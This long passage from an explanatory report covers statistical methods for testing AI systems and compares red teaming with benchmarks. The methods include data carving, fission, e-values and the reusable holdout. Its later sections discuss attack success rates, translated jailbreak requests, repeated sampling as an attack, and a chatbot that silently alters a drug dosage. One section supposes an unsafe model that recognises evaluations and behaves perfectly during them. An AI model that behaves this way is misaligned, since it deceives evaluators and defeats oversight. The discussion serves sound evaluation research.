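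### Carving and fission

Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which discards only the information used to choose what to test. Their guiding principle is "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Suppose many scientists each measure an effect and pursue it only if the estimate is more than one standard error from zero. Among those who pursue an effect that does not exist, 16% will pass the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, rather than 5%. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings the figure back to 5%.

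The tester can use the same reasoning without splitting the prompts. Suppose the tester sends 100 prompts in each category and singles out a category only if it has more failures than any other. Suppose also that the worst category has eight failures and the runner-up has four. The worst category needed at least five failures to be singled out, so reaching five is no evidence against it. At a true failure rate of 2%, a category reaches five failures 5.1% of the time and eight failures 0.09% of the time. Only about 1.8% of categories that reach five would therefore reach eight, which is rare enough for the tester to raise the alarm. If the runner-up had seven failures, the worst category would have needed eight to be singled out, so its eight failures would be no evidence against it.

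Carving can also use the whole second part of a split data set and whatever information is left in the first part after it has been used to choose variables. Fithian and colleagues compared carving with data splitting in simulations with 100 observations and 200 variables, seven of which mattered. They chose variables with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most variables' effects to zero. The table's last column covers the simulations in which the lasso found all seven.

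| Method | Observations used to choose | Chance of choosing all seven | Chance of confirming a true variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 50 | 9% | 93% |
| Carving | 50 | 9% | 99% |
| Splitting | 75 | 68% | 47% |
| Carving | 75 | 68% | 97% |
| Carving | 100 | 99% | 80% |

Splitting and carving both kept the false-positive rate at 5% or 6%. When 75 observations were used to choose variables, splitting left 25 for the test and missed more than half of the true variables, while carving missed 3%. When Fithian and colleagues chose variables with 98 observations instead of all 100, carving's chance of confirming a true variable rose from 80% to 91%. They could not explain why two observations made so much difference.

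Carving requires an exact rule for choosing which category to test. If the tester might also have picked a category because its replies sounded strange, nobody can say how many failures it needed to be picked. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of such methods, adds that standard statistical tools no longer work, because the data used to choose and the data used to test are not independent. For some rules, researchers can calculate the right threshold only by simulation.

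Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, restore the freedom to choose in any way by adding noise to the data. For example, a computer could flip each of the tester's 2,000 pass-or-fail results with a probability of 2%. The tester sees only the altered results and can plot them, sort them or show them to an expert before choosing a category. The computer then reveals the original results.

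In a category with a true failure rate of 2%, about four of the 100 altered results will be failures. Half of these will be real, because real failures left unchanged are as common as passes the computer switched to failures. If the tester picks a category that shows ten failures and its true rate is 2%, each of the ten has an even chance of being real, and nine or more will be real only about 1% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, about 81% of the failures shown will be real. The tester doesn't need to correct for having looked at twenty categories, because the test depends only on how many of the ten are real.

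Fission uses every observation both for choosing and for testing. Leiner and colleagues consider this an advantage when a few rare observations carry much of the information, since a split could put all of them in one part. But the added noise makes the choice harder, and researchers must know how the data vary. The calculation above assumes that prompts succeed or fail independently, so it would be wrong for ten prompts in ten wordings each, since wordings of the same prompt are likely to succeed or fail together.

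The mathematics is also harder for some kinds of data. Leiner and colleagues split normally distributed measurements into two independent parts, but the two versions of the tester's results are not independent, so the tester must allow for one when analysing the other. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, describe how to get independent parts from many more distributions. Even with normally distributed data, researchers must know how much the measurements vary to add the right amount of noise. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) discusses this requirement in studies that sort data into clusters and then ask how the clusters differ.

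### Correcting for every claim on the list

The tester can also use all 2,000 results and require stronger evidence. A category that fails 2% of the time produces five or more failures in 100 tests 5.1% of the time, so a tester who named the category beforehand needs six failures to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the tester instead picks from twenty categories after seeing the results, each category can contribute only a twentieth of that 5%, or 0.25%. Seven or more failures occur 0.4% of the time, so the tester needs eight.

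This correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, works even if failures in different categories are related, but it makes real problems easier to miss. A category with a true failure rate of 8% reaches eight failures only about 55% of the time. Splitting did better in this example because it concentrated the later prompts on the categories most likely to have real problems.

Bonferroni's correction tests each category separately, but several moderately bad categories can together be strong evidence. Goeman and Solari's method uses this combined evidence. It lets researchers pick any set of hypotheses after looking at the data, then puts an upper limit on how many of them are false leads. The method is based on an older procedure called closed testing.

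Suppose there are only three categories: forgery, fraud and stalking. For each category, the tester tests the claim that it fails at most 2% of the time. The tester also tests, for each pair, the claim that both categories meet this standard, and then the claim that all three do. In closed testing, the tester rejects a claim only if its own test rejects it and the tests for every larger group containing the same categories also reject.

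Suppose this leads the tester to reject the claims about forgery alone, each of the three pairs, and the whole group, but not the claims about fraud alone or stalking alone. Forgery therefore falls short of the standard. At least one of fraud and stalking does too, though the tester doesn't know which. Someone who investigates both will follow at most one false lead.

The tester can safely choose categories after seeing the data because the limits can be wrong only if one particular test is wrong. That test covers the group of all categories that really meet the standard, and it wrongly rejects this group at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't, closed testing cannot reject any smaller group within it, because that would require rejecting the larger group too. The limits are then correct for every possible selection at once, including the one the tester chooses.

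Goeman and Solari apply the method to 16 possible side effects of a drug. Each has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the drug does not cause that side effect. The smallest is 0.02, and none is significant after the usual corrections for multiple testing. Three of the side effects, diarrhoea, nausea and mouth inflammation, affect the digestive tract and have p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08. A researcher who notices this can state with 95% confidence that the drug causes at least one of the three. The researcher can also conclude that the drug causes at least four of the six side effects with the smallest p-values. These conclusions assume that the 16 tests are independent, which Goeman and Solari admit is open to dispute.

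Choosing hypotheses after seeing the data gives up some certainty. In another example, a standard program selected four of ten body measurements as predictors of men's weight. Goeman and Solari could be confident that at least one of the four mattered. If they had named the same four before seeing the data, they could have been confident that at least two did.

Computation is also a limitation, since n hypotheses require 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or just over a million when n is 20. Goeman and Solari found that this becomes impractical somewhere between 20 and 30 hypotheses, but shortcuts exist for some kinds of test. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) reports that such shortcuts can handle more than a million hypotheses in about a second.

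### A holdout that researchers can use again

Machine learning researchers usually split their data. They train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, called the holdout. The first measurement is fair, but if they change the model because of the result, the model begins to fit the holdout, and they need new data for another fair measurement.

*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a way to use the same holdout many times. Researchers may do anything they like with the training data, but they can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If they want to know a model's accuracy, Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the researchers learn only that the holdout figure is similar. If the figures are far apart, it returns the holdout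 figure with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold for what counts as close.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. If researchers learn almost nothing about the individual cases in the holdout, they cannot fit a model to chance patterns in those cases.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem using simulated data with no real relationships. They gave each of 20,000 cases 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, and used half of the cases as the holdout. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label, kept only those whose correlations also appeared in the holdout, and combined the best 500 into a model. No model can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time. But when the analyst tested the model on the ordinary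 holdout, its accuracy appeared to exceed 63%, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the measurements. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 measurements were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good model from them while using Thresholdout.

The guarantee covers questions about the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases a model gets right. Researchers can base each question on earlier answers, so they don't have to list their questions beforehand. The cases must be independent draws from the population of interest. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number for which the two figures disagree can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this as a limitation and proposes a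 different mechanism for checking hypotheses before publication.

A holdout has to be very large for the formal guarantee to apply. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the theorem in full. Suppose researchers want to ask 100 questions and get every answer right to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and allow for ten disagreements. For the theorem to cover them, they would need a holdout of about 55 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use. Their experiment, which used looser settings, shows that the method can work with 10,000 cases, but the proof does not guarantee it. With a total of 2,000 prompts, our tester would do better to split them once.

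### Evidence that allows for stopping

All the tests of the twenty categories so far use a fixed number of prompts. A tester who sees seven failures in 100, one short of the threshold, cannot send more prompts and apply the same rule. E-values remove this restriction. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

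Suppose the tester wants to test the claim that a category fails at most 2% of the time, and has a failure rate of 5% in mind as the alternative. The e-value starts at 1. A failure is 2.5 times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 2%, so the tester multiplies the e-value by 2.5 for each failure. For each pass, the tester multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Eight failures and 92 passes give

2.5⁸ × (0.95/0.98)⁹² ≈ 87.

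With twenty categories, the tester raises the alarm when any category's e-value reaches 400, which is 20 divided by 5%. The category with eight failures has not reached 400, but the tester may keep sending prompts in that category. Two more failures in the next twelve prompts would bring its e-value to just over 400.

The proof is short. At a true failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier for one prompt is

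0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,

and at lower rates it is less than 1. The e-value therefore averages at most 1 after any number of prompts. Suppose the tester stops as soon as it reaches 400. Stopping has the same effect as multiplying by 1 from then on, so the average still cannot exceed 1. If more than one in 400 such tests reached 400, those tests alone would push the average above 1. The chance that a category meeting the standard *ever* reaches 400 is therefore at most 1 in 400, however long the tester continues. For twenty categories, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5%.

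The tester can also use all the results so far to decide which category gets the next prompt. The alternative of 5% can change during the test too, as long as the new rate applies only to later prompts. The tester cannot choose the alternative to fit results already seen. After eight failures in 100, an alternative of 8% would give a ratio of about 196 instead of 87, but a ratio calculated with the best-fitting rate averages more than 1 when the hypothesis is true. Likewise, the likelihood ratio of 47 for the poems is not an e-value, because the tester thought of poems, and of a rate of 10%, after seeing the two failures.

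The freedom to continue makes the test less sensitive if the tester stops at exactly 100 prompts, because a category then needs ten failures to reach an e-value of 400, compared with eight under Bonferroni's correction. A category that fails 8% of the time takes about 140 prompts on average to reach 400. Sensitivity also depends on the choice of alternative. With 5% as the alternative, the e-value tends to shrink for any category that fails less than about 3.3% of the time. The test would therefore probably never detect a category with a true rate of 3%, even though such a category falls short of the standard.

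E-values can also combine evidence from different experiments. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, describes POPPER, a system in which AI agents try to refute a hypothesis. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. An agent derives a prediction from the hypothesis and designs a test of it, which might involve analysing an existing database or running a simulation. The system adds the result to the evidence so far and decides whether to continue. Each new test can depend on earlier results.

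POPPER's tests produce p-values, which it must convert to e-values before multiplying them. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, which is no evidence either way. Two p-values of 0.01 multiply to an e-value of 25, enough to pass a threshold of 20, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5%.

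The calculation guards against chance results, but not against a badly chosen test. Suppose an agent shows that ZAP70 is active in the cells that make interleukin-2. This would also be true if a third gene controlled both, but a small p-value from this test would raise the e-value as much as the same p-value from a better one. POPPER also starts from an existing hypothesis, which stays the same while the agents explore ways to test it.

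### Choosing a dose and testing it in one trial

Drug companies often run one trial to choose a dose and another to test it. A seamless trial does both. It might begin with four doses and a placebo. At a planned interim analysis, the researchers choose the most promising dose, and from then on new patients receive either that dose or the placebo. The final analysis uses data from patients in both stages.

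To do this validly, the researchers decide beforehand how to combine the stages. One simple rule, with a false-positive rate of 5%, is to multiply the p-values from the two stages and declare success if the product is at most 0.0087. The first p-value must be corrected for the choice among four doses. If the chosen dose has a p-value of 0.02 in the first stage, Bonferroni's correction raises it to 0.08. If the p-value among the new patients is 0.06, the product is 0.0048 and the trial succeeds, although neither 0.08 nor 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level.

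The rule works because two independent p-values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, have a product of 0.0087 or less only 5% of the time. The researchers can choose a dose for reasons they did not foresee, such as side effects, because the correction covers all four doses. But they have to measure the outcome soon enough to choose before recruitment ends. A difference between early and late patients can also make the combined result hard to interpret.

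Regulators have been drafting common rules for such trials. On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, endorsed a draft guideline called E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Public consultation on the draft closed in the European Union on 30 November 2025. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* explains that an adaptive design allows "prospectively planned modifications" as data accumulate. The European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, likewise limits the guideline to confirmatory trials in which researchers have specified the possible changes beforehand.

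The draft ICH E20 guideline expects companies to justify using an adaptive design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, February 2026) reports that companies and industry groups praised the guideline overall but objected that this expectation seemed to demand more work than a conventional trial would. Regulators have reason to ask for a justification, because only the plan shows which changes the analysis has allowed for.

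### Two-stage genome studies

Geneticists looking for the causes of a disease may test hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where people differ. To save money, they often test all the markers in some participants and then only the most promising ones in the rest. Many treated this second stage as a replication and judged each marker by the second group's results alone.

*Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), by Skol and colleagues, argued that geneticists should combine the evidence from both stages instead. Suppose two markers each score 3 standard deviations from what chance would produce in the second stage. In the first stage, one scored 4 and the other barely qualified with 1.7. An analysis of the second stage alone treats them as equally promising. If both stages have the same number of participants, the combined scores are (4 +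 3)/√2 = 4.9 and (1.7 + 3)/√2 = 3.3. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) says joint analysis has greater power because it uses the strength of the first-stage result as well as the fact that it passed a threshold.

Joint analysis includes the evidence used to select a marker, so the correction for multiple testing must cover every marker that could have been selected. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes a study that began with 3,205 genes and followed up only some of them. The researchers still corrected their joint analysis for all 3,205.

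The higher threshold in a joint analysis can have very little effect on its power to detect real associations. *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* used simulated data on 9,187 markers for rheumatoid arthritis, so the researchers could check their findings against the genes that affected the disease in the simulation. A marker needed a score of 4.547 in the joint analysis and 4.512 in replication, yet the joint analysis found more significant markers near the major genes than replication did.

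Joint analysis is more powerful, but a separate replication can help detect laboratory errors, an advantage these comparisons leave out. If an error in the first stage made a marker look important, it also inflates the combined score, but testing a second group in another laboratory could reveal it. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* distinguishes joint analyses that assume the two stages are alike from those that allow them to differ. Researchers who suspect a difference can also look at the two results separately.

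In family studies, geneticists can screen and test genetic markers in the same people. *Joint Analysis for Genome-Wide Association Studies in Family-Based Designs* (Sha, Zhang and Zhang, 2011) describes an earlier method that chooses markers by comparing different families, then tests them by comparing relatives within each family. The method resembles data fission, except that the two sources of information come from family structure rather than from added noise. Sha and colleagues drew on work by Skol and colleagues to argue that this method may also waste evidence, and they proposed analyzing the two sources together.

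### What has to come first

All these designs require researchers to settle something before they see the evidence that will count for the claim. Some require them to list the possible claims, or fix the rule for choosing among them, before they see any data. Others let them explore part of the evidence first, but require them to state the claim before they see the rest. This difference affects whether a design can deal with a new kind of failure, such as the chatbot that silently changed a dosage while summarising a patient's file.

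| Design | What researchers must settle | Can a new kind of failure enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The claim, before opening the second part | Yes, if the second part can reveal it |
| Carving | The exact rule for choosing a claim | Only if the rule already covers it |
| Fission | The claim, before seeing the original results | Only if the recorded results can reveal it |
| Bonferroni's correction, closed testing | The full list of claims | No |
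| Reusable holdout | Each question, before Thresholdout answers it | Yes, if someone can score it in the stored cases |
| E-values | The hypothesis and the multipliers, before the next result | Yes, but only later results count |
| Seamless trials, two-stage genome studies | The doses or markers, and how to combine the stages | No |

A tester with twenty categories might try to get round the problem by adding a twenty-first, "anything else". The tester can't test this category like the others, because it has no scoring rule. If the tester decides what counts as a failure while reading the replies, almost any large collection will contain something strange enough to count.

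Splitting and e-values avoid this by letting the tester define the failure partway through the study. After noticing one altered dosage, the tester can write a scoring rule, such as "the summary gives a different dose from the file", and then count altered dosages in unread transcripts or in the replies to new prompts. The transcript that suggested the rule should not count towards the failure rate.

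The reusable holdout has an advantage here because the tester can test a new question on old transcripts without reading them. With fission of pass-or-fail results, the tester would have to go back to the transcripts, because results for forgery and fraud contain no information about dosages.

Keeping transcripts in reserve helps only if they contain the situation the tester wants to study. Suppose all 2,000 prompts ask for help with crimes, and the chatbot summarised a patient's file only because one prompt included it. The unread transcripts may contain no other patient files. If so, the tester could not use any of these designs to estimate how often the chatbot alters dosages when doctors ask for a summary, and would have to write new prompts.

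## What do red teaming and benchmarks each show about an AI system?

Red teams mostly supply evidence for possibility claims, such as "this chatbot can alter a dosage," while benchmarks mostly supply evidence for frequency claims, such as "this chatbot alters fewer than one dosage in a thousand." A transcript in which a chatbot changes a dosage shows that it can do this, but not how often this will happen to the doctors who rely on it. Either method can provide some evidence for the other kind of claim, but only under conditions that few test reports document.

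### What one failure proves

A company that receives such a transcript should send the prompt again and have a pharmacist read the replies, in case the red team misread the patient's file. Kaur puts the strength of the evidence from a reproduced failure at 1 divided by the check's false-positive rate, assuming that the check always finds the failure in a chatbot capable of it. If the check would confirm an imaginary failure once in 100 times, a confirmed failure is 100 times as likely with a chatbot that can fail this way as with one that cannot. Finding no failure is very weak evidence that the chatbot cannot fail. A chatbot that altered one dosage in a million would get through 520 summaries without an error 99.95% of the time, almost as often as a chatbot that never altered any.

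A red-teaming transcript doesn't show how often a failure occurs, because readers seldom know how many attempts preceded it and the same prompt can produce different replies. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, that after a prompt has produced a harmful response, testers may still not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, or why it worked. Most flaws in ordinary software are easier to reproduce and explain.

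A harmful response also doesn't show how much harm someone could do with it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what the same people could have done using a web search. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues included a web-search comparison group.

One failure in a test of known size is evidence of how often the system fails, though sometimes in an unexpected direction. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 prompts and compares each harm rate with half that rate.

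| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. Kaur concludes that at this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, but the clean one favours it more. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and it favours the higher rate.

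### How much a clean result is worth

The calculation behind the 299 prompts also works in reverse. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that a model with harm rate p passes n independent prompts, equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the harm rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. (Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.) Kaur, who works for a security firm's research group, does not present this old formula as new. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, passes a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, so a clean result cannot rule out that rate.

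Whether one in 174 is good enough depends on how bad a failure would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then ask for evidence of 100 to one. For a clean result to favour half a given harm rate over the full rate by 100 to one, the test needs 915 prompts if the full rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, 92,097 if it is 0.01% and 921,028 if it is 0.001%. Comparing each rate with zero instead would only halve these numbers. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling, and advises laboratories to look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

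Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Certifying that a single model fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 prompts.

These figures all assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts usually aren't, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts form 20 families of 26, and results within a family have a mild correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (26 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.5, leaving the equivalent of 149 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this number is only an approximation and should not go into the formula for the upper limit. A fuller calculation, which lets the failure rate vary between families, raises the highest harm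 rate consistent with a clean result from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

What the testers count also matters. Kaur discusses the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that for 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a user would have received one. In nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

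Dependence between test results is worst when a model can recognise a test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of noticing that it is being evaluated, and behaves perfectly throughout if it does. It will produce a clean result at least half the time, however many prompts the tester sends. A safe model would therefore be at most twice as likely as this one to produce even a million refusals in a row.

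### A clean result in one language

A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Most of those queries were harmless, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what people ask when they want to misuse a model.

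*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, gave the model harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the 75 English requests drew an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%) did. The English result alone gives an upper limit of about 4% on the rate of unsafe responses, which evidently did not hold for the other languages.

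Gaikwad's significance test gives a probability of 0.13% for a gap like this if the true rates were equal. The test treats the 375 results as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five translations. A stricter check compares each language with English separately. Each language had between five and eight unsafe responses, and a gap of that size from English would arise by chance between 0.3% and 3% of the time. A more serious doubt is that another model scored the responses, and no speaker of the languages checked its scores. Some of the 35 unsafe responses may be errors of translation or scoring.

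However, when Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though the company had done the final stage of training only in English. They did not know whether this would hold for languages with less training text, such as those in Gaikwad's test. A company that finds no problems in English still has to test the other languages or argue that they don't matter.

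### When a clean red-team campaign counts

A red team that searches for harm and finds none has also produced a null result. To weigh it, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q1, the chance that the search elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. An unsafe model survives n independent searches with probability (1 − q1)^n. Dividing this by the same probability for an acceptable model gives the likelihood ratio:

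[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding no harm is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur states such results in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so this one provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable model on 0.05%.

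Another campaign also finds harm in 90% of unsafe models, but in 85% of acceptable ones too. One clean result from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five have a ratio of (2/3)⁵, which favours the acceptable model by about 7.6 to one, or 2.92 bits. That is slightly less evidence than one clean result from the campaign that separates the two kinds of model. The two campaigns would look equally good to someone who knew only that each finds harm in 90% of unsafe models.

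The same arithmetic applies when a campaign finds harm. A finding from the more selective campaign favours "unsafe" by nine to one, but a finding from the indiscriminate one favours it by only 1.06 to one. Some real exercises may resemble the indiscriminate campaign. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six cases of red teaming, most of them by AI companies. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. If a red team finds something in nearly every model, a company has to decide which models to withhold by how serious the findings are, rather than by whether there are any.

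The n in the formula is the number of whole campaigns, so a tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Suppose an unsafe model is vulnerable to three of ten approaches, and a tester picks one of the ten at random and spends all 100 prompts on variations of it. There is a 70% chance that the tester picks an approach that doesn't work, and then all 100 prompts will fail. Someone who treated the prompts as 100 independent trials, each with a 30% chance of success, would put the probability of 100 failures at about 3 in 10¹⁶ and declare the model safe with far too much confidence. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

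To run a second trial, the red team has to start again with different testers or a different random seed, and without knowledge of the first attempt. Even then, five teams that learned their trade from the same manual may all miss the same flaw. Suppose a campaign has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing if the model is acceptable and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. Five clean campaigns would favour the acceptable model by 59,049 to one if they were independent, but by only nine to one if the teams always succeed or fail together.

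### Why a red team needs a positive control

Kaur chose the rates in these examples to illustrate the formula and did not measure them in a real campaign. To measure q1, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. If a red team has never found the flaw in a model that has it, nobody can tell how strongly its failure to find the flaw in a new model suggests that the flaw is absent. Kaur observes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests find the flaws in them.

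A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of q1. Suppose testers build ten models that occasionally alter dosages, and the red team catches nine. The 95% confidence interval for q1 runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With q0 still at 10%, a clean campaign favours the acceptable model by nine to one if q1 is 90%, but by only about two to one if q1 is 56%.

The control must also be about as hard to catch as the flaw that worries the company. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that red teams testing a model's safeguards should also test a version without them, to see whether the safeguards make a difference. The unguarded version is a weak positive control, because almost any red team can get harmful output from it, and success there doesn't show that the team would find a subtle gap in a guarded model. Similarly, if the control doesn't hide its flaw when it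 detects a test, the measured q1 will be too high for a model that does.

The acceptable rate, q0, is even harder to measure because testers need models they already know to be acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper limit when the rate is unknown. This understates the value of a clean campaign, which is safer than overstating it.

### What an attack success rate measures

Many red teams skip these calculations and report the share of attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two such rates can be compared. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate and argue that researchers should first define the quantity it estimates. The definition has three parts: a success criterion for which responses count as undesirable; a distribution of goals, covering what attackers want from the system and how often; and the conditions, such as what attackers know and what resources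 they have. They call the three together a probabilistic threat model.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying quantities makes sense. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure.

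Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that resembles the mismatched drug trial. It reported a success rate of 89% for one method of attack and 31% for another. The first method succeeded if the most promising of 392 replies to each request met the criterion, while the second had only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

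Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how far repetition alone could go. An earlier study had ranked 17 attack methods using 160 requests, and allowed each method about 50 attempts per request. They put the same requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, and drew 50 varied replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for the unaltered requests with one reply each, 88% for its best method on this model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But if an attack method succeeds less often than asking the same question 50 times, its results are not evidence that it adds anything.

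No formula converts a one-reply rate into a fifty-reply rate. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying each time it replies to any request. Both have a one-reply rate of 20%, but with 50 replies, the first model's rate is still 20% and the second's is almost 100%. A company needs the one-reply rate if it is worried about people who ask once and give up, and the fifty-reply rate if it is worried about determined attackers.

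Judges can distort a comparison even when the quantities match. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Out of 100 responses from system A, it catches 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, for a measured harmful-response rate of 46%. For system B, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a measured rate of 60%, which makes system A look clearly safer.

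Wrong flags matter most when harm is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's responses is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful responses but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reported rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged responses will be harmless. Missed harm also weakens clean results. If a judge misses half of all harmful responses, a clean result on 520 prompts limits the true rate to about 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

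The requests may also be poor examples of harm. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI providers' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one of the ten political requests, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Sending more requests of this kind would have made the estimate more precise without making it a measure of safety.

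### What is red teaming for?

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming that produces no numbers can still serve as an "existence proof" and bring up problems that nobody knew to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and make "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" one of their eight lessons. They argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, while a model with new abilities may cause harms nobody has defined yet. For example, when models became more persuasive, Microsoft's red team began to explore whether criminals could use one to automate scams. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, since benchmarks make it easy to compare models.

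The team's own practice separates red teaming from benchmarking less clearly than its lesson does. In one operation, the red team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This was a small benchmark, since it had a set of prompts, a scoring rule and a count. *Reality Check* (2025) also lists checking that existing safeguards work as a purpose of red teaming, and such a check tests a stated claim.

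In 2024, Feffer and colleagues concluded from six cases and 104 research papers that there was no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what a report should contain. They warned that presenting it as a fix for every risk "verges on security theater". Yet in all six cases the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. These conclusions are compatible because a search can be good at finding flaws and still give little reason to think none remain.

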